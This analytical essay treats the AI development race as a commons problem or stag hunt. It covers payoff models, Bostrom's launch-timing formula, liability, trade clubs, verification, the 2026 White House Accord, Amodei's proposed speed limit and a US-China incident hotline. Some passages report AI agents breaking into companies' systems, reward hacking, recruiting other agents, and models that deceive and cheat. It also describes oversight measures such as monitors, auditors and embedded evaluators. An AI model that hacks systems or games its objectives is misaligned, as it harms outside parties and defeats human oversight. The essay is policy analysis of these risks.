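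Tan also predicts that a limited disaster would not slow the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs. OpenAI's two-week pause after the July 2026 break-in is only weak evidence against this, because the company needed to secure its own systems.

The equations assume two identical, risk-neutral players and a prize that goes almost entirely to one of them. Under those assumptions, they answer Barnett's objection. A disaster that kills the racer along with everyone else need not deter racing, because staying out offers no protection.

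### What waiting costs

Barnett's other point, that the benefits of AI are also shared, is harder to answer. If advanced AI would cure diseases, people it would have saved die during each month of delay. In Hardin's example, this would be like every extra cow also fertilising the pasture for everybody. If the fertiliser did more good than the grazing did harm, the herdsmen would keep too few cows, and labs in the same position would be developing AI too slowly.

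*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left, and that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them another 1,400 years on average. Launching it at once then raises life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, where x is the chance that it kills everyone. This is true for any x below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

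The 97% compares launching now with never launching. Most people who want a delay want to launch later and more safely, and for them Bostrom's timing formula is more relevant. Rearranged, it gives the risk at which waiting stops being worthwhile:

(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate without superintelligence (2.5%, if people have 40 years left), m₁ is the rate with it (0.07%), and r is the rate at which safety research reduces the risk. If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, r is 10.5%, and the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to 19%. That takes about nine years if the risk starts at 50%, and eight months if it starts at 20%.

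In his more detailed models, Bostrom assumes that safety research goes fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. The best course in these models is usually to reach that point quickly and then pause for a few months or years before full release. Bostrom also notes that a pause could backfire, for instance by pushing work into less careful countries or military programmes, or by coming too early and making people unwilling to try another.

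The death rate in the formula is too high for short delays. About 0.76% of the world's population dies each year, or 170,000 people a day, but the formula uses 2.5%. A constant 2.5% gives the right average lifespan but puts too many of the deaths in the first few years. With today's rate, the acceptable risk at launch falls from 19% to about 6%, though it would rise again as the present population aged. A starting risk of 20% would then justify waiting several years.

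Bostrom acknowledges a larger limitation: the calculation counts only people who are alive now. Humanity can wait much longer for safer AI than individuals can. Suppose the aim is for humanity to survive, and it faces a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction from other causes. The same formula then gives an acceptable risk of about 0.9%, and a wait of 29 years if the risk from AI starts at 20%.

The gap between individuals' interests and humanity's also weakens the argument that self-preservation will keep labs careful. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) found that humanity might rationally accept a risk of a few per cent, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more. A founder who fears dying of old age has a reason to hurry that future generations don't share.

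People disagree sharply about whose interests should count. Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, defends acceleration for the sake of the billions alive today, and observes that people make almost every other decision without asking about its effects over billions of years. The mathematician Olle Häggström, at 58, has more to gain from acceleration than most people, but he finds the case for it "abhorrent" in present circumstances. In *Full speed ahead*, he mentions the chance that AI will kill him before he turns 65.

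Even if only living people count, the case for full speed depends on a low estimate of the risk. About 0.06% of the population dies each month. Even if we generously assume that AI would end death immediately, delaying it by a month saves lives if the delay lowers the chance of AI killing everyone by more than about 0.06 percentage points. In Gan's model, a month's delay at full speed removes about 6% of the cumulative hazard. The break-even point is then a total risk of about 1%, or a little over 3% with Bostrom's higher death rate. In the surveys Gan cites, the median AI researcher estimates the risk at 5% to 10%, above both. Counting economic growth too would raise the break-even point, and counting future generations would lower it.

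Slowing down can also reduce safety if only one side does it. In the comments on *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, Carl Shulman, who co-wrote the 2013 paper *Racing to the Precipice*, argued that an American slowdown without an agreement would shrink the country's lead over China. Both would then reach the most dangerous stage at nearly the same time, with less time for precautions. Another commenter suggested that China might slow down as well, since its developers copy American models and use smuggled American chips. Shulman partly agreed but still expected the gap to narrow. He supports international agreements, so his objection is only to unilateral restraint.

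### Thin ice

Katja Grace, who leads the research group AI Impacts, argued in a 2023 article for *Time* that the usual picture of AI development as an arms race is wrong. She compared AI developers to a crowd on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. They could all reach the riches by walking carefully. But one of them may be tempted to sprint, even though that would probably break the ice, because someone clumsier might sprint anyway.

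In an arms race, a country that builds weapons faster ends up better armed. Somebody who runs on thin ice may only drown sooner. If drowning is likely enough, the runner would rather walk as long as Bob walks too, as in a stag hunt. The runner's worry that Bob is clumsier is an example of what Tan calls the saviour premium. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists the same worry among the objections to slowing down, in the form that criticism would discourage the friendliest and most careful companies, so the reckless ones would reach advanced AI first.

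Whether states are in a risky position depends on how they value the possible outcomes. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either race to superintelligence or pause. A side that races is more likely to win, but if it wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control. A side that pauses and still wins is certain to stay in control. A safe victory is worth 1, a catastrophe is worth −C to both sides, and losing to a safe rival in a winner-take-all contest is worth 0.

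For two equally capable states, their formulas give these limits:

| Contest | Both race if C is below | Both pause if C is above |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Loser keeps 30% of the value of a safe victory | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Winner takes all, but speed matters less because the technology is more uncertain | 0.8 | 2.2 |

Between the two limits, the game is a stag hunt, and the outcome depends on trust.

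A government with a C of 9 would accept at most a 10% chance of catastrophe for a 90% chance of safe victory, if the alternative were certain defeat by a safe rival. With a C of 1.6, it would accept up to a 38% chance of catastrophe. If catastrophe means the death of the whole population, few governments would openly take either gamble, so the model makes a moratorium look surprisingly achievable.

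However, the result depends heavily on the 15% figure. A government that thought racing carried only a 1% risk, but gave it the same advantage in speed, would race against a pausing rival unless C was above about 38. Governments that disagree about the danger could therefore be playing different games.

An unequal contest can also break a moratorium. Suppose the leader would win 90% of the time if both sides moved at the same pace. The leader then pauses whenever C is above 1.0, whatever the laggard does, but the laggard takes advantage of the pause and races if C is below 3.7. Roussel and colleagues call the range between these two values "subversion".

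They think the world is moving towards a moratorium because people increasingly fear losing control of AI. Their evidence includes the 2023 open letter, a poll in which 61% of Americans saw AI as a threat to humanity, and President Biden's executive order on AI safety. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, which suggests that public alarm doesn't determine government policy. Two members of the team, Risto Uuk and Anthony Aguirre, belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

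The number of actors is another reason to doubt the comparison with climate change. In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), Bostrom distinguished two ways incentives could lead to disaster. In the first, a few powerful actors could each cause enormous destruction and be tempted to strike first, as in a nuclear standoff where a surprise attack could disarm the enemy. In the second, many actors each do slight damage that adds up, as with emissions.

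The AI race falls between climate change and nuclear fallout. It has a few powerful competitors, any of which might cause a catastrophe alone, but like polluters they would cause it as a side effect of pursuing something else. An emissions treaty can survive some cheating because one small country's emissions hardly change the total, but a single lab could defeat the purpose of an AI treaty by cheating.

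### Dasdan's index

In *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), computer scientist Ali Dasdan tries to compare such problems with a single number. Dasdan grades each problem from 1 (low) to 4 (extreme) on five conditions, then raises 10 to the power of the average grade.

| Condition | Antibiotics | Climate change | Nuclear rivalry | Transformative AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number and variety of actors | 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
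| Harm to others | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Incentive to defect if others do | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Collective loss | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Difficulty of enforcement | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Average grade | 2.6 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| Index | 398 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 3,981 |

The grades are Dasdan's judgements. Raising any grade by one step multiplies the index by 1.58, and the whole gap between climate change and AI comes from three steps. One is for enforcement, and the other two are for the incentive to defect, because Dasdan assumes that a country or company that falls behind in AI can never catch up.

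In December 2025, Dasdan wrote that AI was harder to govern than the historical cases by "orders-of-magnitude". An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, but the gap is a factor of four. The November 2026 version keeps all four scores but corrects the claim to "about four times".

Even the factor of four depends on using 10 as the base, a choice Dasdan admits is somewhat arbitrary. With a base of 2, AI would score only 1.5 times as high as climate change. The grade for the number of actors is also debatable. Dasdan's lowest grade is for a few actors with stable identities, which describes the leading labs fairly well. With that grade, the score for AI would drop from 3,981 to 1,585.

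The ranking may still be right, since the AI race does differ from climate change in the prize for coming first and the difficulty of inspection. But the ranking can't show that the race is a commons problem. Dasdan concedes in the latest version that the race may be an assurance problem, also called a stag hunt, and that a high score doesn't prove that defecting is the best choice whatever others do.

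### If there is no catastrophe

All of these models assume some chance of disaster. In *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change*, Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues (2026) reject that assumption. They think any rational estimate of the chance of an AI apocalypse "should be minuscule".

Hattiangadi and colleagues mainly dispute a forecast by Alan Chan and others, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Chan and colleagues expect AI to take over AI research completely by 2028 and then to improve itself very quickly. Hattiangadi and colleagues reply that progress could stall for lack of data, better hardware or some idea that nobody has had yet. They argue that nobody can give a precise route to AGI, and that if people don't know how to build a machine more intelligent than themselves, there is little reason to expect their machines to know how to do so.

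Hattiangadi and colleagues also reject the common account of the July 2026 break-in, in which OpenAI's agents "went rogue". They think language models have no intentions and that these ones were reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task in a way the designers didn't intend. Robot vacuum cleaners have done the same. The researchers hold OpenAI fully responsible because it trained the models to persist, removed many safeguards and supervised them poorly.

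The argument about AGI moves too quickly from uncertainty to near-impossibility. If nobody knows what AGI requires, nobody knows that it is far away. Developers also don't need to understand how to do a task before they can train a system to do it. Biologists could not write down rules that reliably predicted a protein's shape, but Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold to predict it.

Many researchers also see a substantial risk. Roussel and colleagues cite a survey of more than 2,700 of them. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% gave outcomes as bad as human extinction at least a 10% chance. These are opinions, and experts can share the same mistakes. But the lack of a roadmap is not a strong enough argument to outweigh those opinions and call the risk minuscule.

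The argument about the break-in is stronger. The incident doesn't show that the models wanted anything, and reports that describe them as disobedient employees can mislead. But the companies they hacked suffered the same harm whether or not the models had intentions, and the danger from a more capable system wouldn't depend on human-like intentions either. The comparison to a vacuum cleaner that cheats is also limited, because a vacuum cleaner can't recruit hundreds of others to help it. If OpenAI was careless in the way Hattiangadi and colleagues describe, that strengthens the case for calling the race a commons problem, because the company saved itself trouble and outsiders suffered the harm.

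If Hattiangadi and colleagues are nonetheless right about AGI, neither the catastrophe nor the most dramatic cures would happen, since both depend on AI far beyond today's, and much of the argument over delay would no longer matter. But the race would still do some shared harm. They warn that AI could use 3% of the world's energy by 2030, with most of the additional supply coming from fossil fuels, and that this could bring irreversible climate change closer.

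World emissions add about 0.1°C to peak warming every five years, so data centres that produced 3% of those emissions would add about 0.003°C over the same period. That is too little to support the claim that the AI race threatens a climate catastrophe. The emissions would still be a commons problem, though, because each lab would keep the revenue from its data centres while the whole world shared the warming.

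## Which remedies carry over to AI

A government could deal with the warming from data centres by pricing their carbon emissions, as it would for a steelworks. The other dangers of the AI race are harder to price because nobody has a way to measure them.

### Charging for harm

A carbon price is either a tax on each tonne of carbon dioxide or the price of a permit to emit one. The American power company in the earlier example saved $80 by emitting a tonne that did $149 of harm worldwide. If it had to pay $149, it would stop. A company that would have to spend $200 to avoid a tonne would pay the $149 and keep emitting, which is also the right result, because avoiding the tonne would cost more than the harm it does. Officials can calculate the charge from fuel receipts, and the emitter pays at once, long before most of the harm occurs.

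The obvious unit for a tax on AI is computing, the number of calculations used to train a model, but developers keep finding ways to get the same performance with fewer calculations. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed for a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months. At that rate, the tax's threshold would have to fall to an eighth of its original level within two years to cover equally capable models.

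In November 2026 OpenAI offered a more direct measure of capability called perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Amodei credited the company for it, according to Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026). Perplexity still measures a model's ability, not its danger. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", and that tests of AI capabilities are imprecise and often wrong.

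The charge would also have to be huge. In Gan's model, a lab that breaks the common rule and arrives a month early gains 2.67% of its expected payoff. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. If a lab expected a payoff of that size, the charge would have to exceed $53 billion for each month gained.

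Liability does not need a unit, because a court assesses the harm after it happens. For example, the companies that OpenAI's agents hacked in July 2026 could sue for their losses. The prospect of paying such damages gives a lab a reason to take care.

That reason weakens once the harm exceeds what the company is worth. Suppose a lab worth $2 trillion takes a step that adds a 1% chance of killing 1% of the world's population. At $10 million a life, the disaster would do $820 trillion of harm, so the step does $8.2 trillion of harm on average. The lab can lose no more than its $2 trillion, so its own average loss is $20 billion, and it would take the step for any gain above that. If the disaster killed everyone, no court could collect damages at all.

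American nuclear law deals with part of this problem through shared insurance. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each operator insures its own reactors, and all the operators contribute if an accident costs more than that insurance covers. Together these provide about $16 billion, and Congress would decide who pays for anything beyond that. Because one operator's accident could cost the others money, each has a reason to care how the others run their plants. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the operators set up an institute to inspect their plants.

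A similar pool for AI labs could pay for a serious break-in, but not for the hundreds of billions in damage from the takeover of the internet that Amodei fears. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has suggested making companies pay extra damages for small accidents that could easily have been catastrophes, so that a lab would pay while it still could. But courts would have to judge how close an accident had come to a catastrophe, and researchers disagree about that even for the July incident.

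Amodei wants to keep existing liability law and add regulation to it. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei writes that AI companies should pay for harm they cause through lack of reasonable care, even if they have complied with every safety rule. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic is far too reckless but agrees on this point, and both think liability alone would be too weak.

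### Clubs with a price for staying out

In 2015, the economist William Nordhaus proposed a "climate club" as a remedy for free riding. Members agree on a minimum carbon price and put a tariff on all imports from non-members. A country that stays out avoids the cost of cutting emissions but sells less to the club.

Suppose a country emits 500 million tonnes a year and exports $100 billion of goods to the club. Each extra dollar on the carbon price leads it to cut another 4 million tonnes, starting with those that are cheapest to cut. For simplicity, its exporters bear the whole tariff.

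| Club's carbon price | Emissions cut per year | Yearly cost of the cuts | Tariff that would cost as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25 | 100 million tonnes | $1.25 billion | 1.25% |
| $50 | 200 million tonnes | $5 billion | 5% |
| $100 | 400 million tonnes | $20 billion | 20% |

Doubling the carbon price quadruples the cost of joining, because the country cuts twice as much and pays twice as much per tonne on average. Nordhaus found the same pattern in a model of 15 regions. A tariff of a few per cent could keep a large club together at a carbon price of $25 a tonne, but a price of $100 was much harder to sustain, even with a 10% tariff. Trade penalties are therefore good at enforcing modest sacrifices. The European Union's narrower version, which took full effect in 2026, charges for the carbon emitted in making imported steel, cement and a few other goods.

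The best-known success for trade penalties is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer. Ozone high in the atmosphere blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying it. The treaty set a timetable for phasing out CFCs and barred members from trading them with countries that hadn't joined. As more countries joined, an outsider had fewer places to buy or sell the gases. Developing countries got ten extra years, and from 1991 a fund paid their added cost of switching. Every country has now joined, and they have eliminated about 99% of the chemicals the treaty covers.

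The ozone treaty addressed an easier problem than any climate agreement does. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the phase-out would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it benefits of $1.4 trillion if it acted alone, or $3.6 trillion if every country took part. The ozone layer was therefore not a commons problem for the largest producer, and the treaty's penalties and payments were needed only to bring in countries with less to gain.

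Substitutes helped too. DuPont, the biggest manufacturer of CFCs, publicly supported international limits in 1986. It expected to sell the replacements, and a worldwide limit would also bind its foreign competitors.

Advanced chips are the obvious thing to withhold from countries outside an AI agreement. One Dutch company, ASML, sells the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them. A few governments could therefore offer chips to any country whose labs accepted common limits and refuse them to the rest. Poorer members could get access to AI systems, much as the ozone fund paid for new refrigerators.

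American export controls, by contrast, restrict chip sales to China whatever safety rules Chinese developers follow, so they give those developers no reason to adopt any. The controls may slow China down, which is what Amodei wants from them, but they also encourage China to build its own chip industry, after which the threat of withholding chips would no longer work.

A club would also have to impose a much larger penalty than Nordhaus's tariff. Gan's figures give a rough idea of its size. If a month of secret progress helps a lab as much as a month of suspension hurts it, then deterring a lab that could gain three months by cheating, with a 50% chance of being caught, would take a suspension of more than six months. And the club would have to catch the lab before the race was over.

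### What would give a cheat away

Scientists can detect both nuclear tests and CFC emissions from traces in the air. In 2018, scientists reported that CFC-11 emissions had been rising for years, although countries had said they stopped producing it by 2010. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal producers, and by 2019 global emissions had dropped sharply.

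AI research leaves no such trace, but it does need equipment.

| Source of evidence | What it could show | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and electricity use | Where the large data centres are and roughly how big | What the computers are doing |
| Chip sales, and chips that report their location | Who has advanced chips | Smuggled chips, and the use of lawful ones |
| Records from inside a data centre | How much computing goes to training and how much to customers | Research disguised as customers' work, or done elsewhere |
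| Inspectors with staff access | Test results, safety practices and whether a new model is helping to build the next | Secret sites, and ideas that make training cheaper |

Evidence about hardware is best suited to enforcing a limit on hardware. Inspectors could count the chips at each site, and a government could refuse to permit new sites. But labs use the same chips to serve customers and to train models, so a strict cap would cut useful services as well as dangerous research.

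A limit on research alone would harm customers less but be much harder to check. Under the common rule in Gan's model, labs put only 0.06% of their computing power into capability research. Gan assumes that quadrupling research computing doubles the pace, so a lab that secretly raised its share to 1% would advance about four times as fast. The data centre would look the same from space, and even an inspector inside it would have to notice a change in less than 1% of the work.

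People inside a lab can learn things that satellites can't. Anthropic agreed in October 2026 to let METR assess its models and safety practices. The next month, METR reported that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). A rival or regulator who wanted to enforce a speed limit would need this kind of figure for every lab, but for now METR works at Anthropic by invitation.

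### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the name Trump prefers for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control that it asks of companies:

- Internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, including any attempt to hack other systems.
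- An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
- An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The tech firms' accord to "self-police" is voluntary, sets no penalties and puts no limit on the speed of AI development. Trump called it "morally binding", promised to name someone to oversee it and suggested a committee of about ten people. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies were already doing some of what it asks or had promised to. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, told the reporters that only liability, regulation and a change in "the race dynamics" would reduce the risks.

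Gan reaches a similar conclusion with the takeoff model. Under the accord, each lab still chooses how much computing power to devote to capability research, and it gains as much from speed as it did before signing. The race therefore continues at the same pace unless the audits make safety work more effective, in which case labs speed up.

| Safety research | Risk if labs stay at 50% research | Research share racing labs choose | Risk at that share |
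|---|---|---|---|
| As in the baseline | 75% | 50% | 75% |
| 25% more productive | 63% | 61% | 66% |
| 50% more productive | 51% | 78% | 59% |
| Twice as productive | 32% | 95% | 44% |

The labs offset between a quarter and a third of the added safety by going faster. The accord mentions the possibility of turning the four layers into law, which would make them compulsory but still let the labs decide how fast to go.

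Even so, a risk of 44% is lower than the 57% Gan calculates when one of three labs nearly stops its research. Audits that doubled the value of safety research would be worth having. Nobody knows whether these audits will come close to doubling it, and Gan's model does not measure how well auditors do their job.

Audit quality may depend on competition among auditors. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) calls for rules to keep careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. If labs can choose a cheap and lenient auditor, auditors face their own race to lower prices and standards.

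The verdict that the accord won't slow anyone down also leaves out the delays that audits could cause if the outside auditors have enough influence. Under the accord, companies are expected to fix the problems that auditors find, and a company may have to hold back a model while it does so, though it decides for itself for how long. OpenAI had halted the rollout of a new model because of safety concerns the day before the signing. In Gan's model, a lab picks one speed and never stops for a bad test result.

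AI companies that agreed directly to slow down could break antitrust law, which can bar competitors from jointly holding back a product. The accord's signatories promised only to meet regularly and set safety standards, and Gan cites a law firm's warning that even this may raise antitrust concerns. Ostrom's water producers could meet every month and agree to pump less, but AI companies need the government's permission to do the equivalent, and a government order would be better.

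The 1963 test ban treaty stopped its members from spreading fallout but let them go on building bombs, and it set no penalties. The accord is similar. It tells companies to stop their models from breaking into other people's systems, but it sets no penalties and lets them go on building stronger models.

But treaty members could detect an open-air test and respond with tests of their own. Under the accord, a company's auditors report to its own board, and the company doesn't have to publish their findings. Its rivals may never hear of a breach, so they can't respond to one or be confident that none has occurred.

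The treaty also required its members to stop something they had been doing, and fallout dropped within a few years. The accord does not forbid any type of model or training.

The races that the two agreements did not limit also differ. A warhead can sit in a silo for decades without doing harm, and the arsenals that grew after 1963 have never been used in war. In Gan's model, research adds to the danger every month, even if nobody intends harm. Removing the by-product without limiting the race therefore solves less of the problem for AI than it did for nuclear testing.

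### A speed limit on AI building AI

Amodei signed the accord but told reporters it was only "a start", Basu reports. In his September essay, published two and a half weeks earlier, Amodei had proposed three steps. First, each lab would give outside evaluators the same access as its employees. Next, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments where antitrust law prevented such agreements. Finally, the democracies would seek an agreement with authoritarian states, as far as they could verify one.

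Amodei also explained why he had not supported a pause in 2023. The models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous AI, and he compared studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. Today's models can deceive and cheat, so researchers can study those failings directly. He thinks an extra year or two of this work could greatly reduce the risk.

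Anthropic adopted the first step at once. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf replies that banks accept supervisors because the government requires them to and can impose heavy fines. An evaluator the company invites has no such power. If the evaluators earn much less than the Anthropic staff they work beside, they may apply for jobs at the company, and if the industry pays them matching salaries, they depend on its money. Karpf expects something like the relationship between Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, and Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved its books.

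Karpf objects more broadly to letting a company that is ahead in the race propose the rules for it. He thinks Amodei is sincere, but he also thinks that all the proposals happen to suit Anthropic and that the company will revise them if they get in its way. He points out that Anthropic prepared to sell shares despite Amodei's worries. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company went on to raise $81 billion in November, in the largest initial public offering on record. OpenAI's Sam Altman, by contrast, said in September that his company would delay its own offering until it could "make confident safety decisions".

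Self-interest alone doesn't make a proposal bad. DuPont also stood to gain from limits on CFCs, and its support helped. But governments wrote the Montreal Protocol and tightened it several times as the science improved. Karpf's point is strongest against a system in which Anthropic chooses its evaluators and can dismiss them.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a general rule for pacing. Parekh reports that the testers would be government agencies or licensed outsiders with the power to block both a release and a lab's internal training. Under the pacing rule, a lab could not train or deploy a model above certain levels of capability unless its safety and security had improved to match.

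The speed limit is new. A lab that had trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait before using it to help build the next one. Amodei suggests a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait on itself, during which safety and security researchers can use the new model.

The effect depends on how quickly each model leads to the next. The table assumes that a lab makes no progress while it waits. In practice the lab could keep working with its older models, so the effect would be smaller.

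| Time to build each model without a wait | Models per year, no wait | With 14 days | With 60 days | With 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four months | 3 | 2.7 | 2 | 1.7 |
| One month | 12 | 8.2 | 4 | 3 |

At a pace of one model every four months, a 14-day wait makes little difference. The longer waits would matter most if AI began to produce a new generation every few weeks, which is the runaway process that Amodei wants to prevent. But the speed limit would depend on evaluators to decide which models count as significantly more capable, and only evaluators with access to a lab's internal work could tell whether it was really waiting.

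Anthropic has also postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January at the earliest, and says no incident prompted the delay. It has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 others. On Gan's figures, a lab that arrives six weeks behind two rivals who are level with each other has a 30.9% chance of winning the prize instead of 33.3%. Investors didn't seem to mind, since Anthropic's shares rose 7% to 8% on the day of the announcement. One day's trading is weak evidence that a lab loses little by restraint, especially because the shares had been falling.

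The commons analysis would predict the gap between 14 days and 60, because a lab that wants everyone to wait longer has good reason to accept only a short wait when it acts alone. One would also expect this gap from a company that wants credit for caution while giving up little. The two explanations predict different behaviour once a law is close to passing, because a company that wants the limit would lobby for 60 days or more and accept inspectors it can't dismiss.

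Amodei believes that a careful company can also change its rivals' incentives without a law, through what he calls a "race to the top". When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, caution helps a lab hire better staff, and this private gain makes it less of a sacrifice. This may work for practices that demand little of a lab, but a few recruits would hardly make up for losing the lead. Amodei admits that the strategy works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic induces others to run the race to the top and the race to build AI at once, and that its idea of the top is "woefully inadequate".

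### The hotline

An American law would not bind Chinese labs, and no Chinese lab signed the accord. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold talks on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round due by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) likens the channel to the nuclear hotline. Officials preparing for the visit had discussed early warnings of AI threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*.

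The channel could keep an AI accident from starting a war. If American AI agents broke out of a test and attacked a Chinese power grid, China might take the attack for an act of war. A quick and believable explanation could stop it from retaliating. Rendall and colleagues count war among the three main dangers of an AI race, along with being overtaken and losing control of AI.

A hotline does not slow anyone down. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on theirs in June 1963, about six weeks before they signed the test ban. Calls between leaders may build some of the trust that a stag hunt requires, but the test ban also needed a limit that each side could verify and preferred to keep.

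Trump has shown little interest in a limit of that kind. On the day he signed the accord, he said he had not wanted to do much with China on AI "because we're leading. Why would I want to do anything?" The Joint Chiefs gave a similar reason for rejecting a test ban in 1954. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If so, an American sprint could provoke China into racing.
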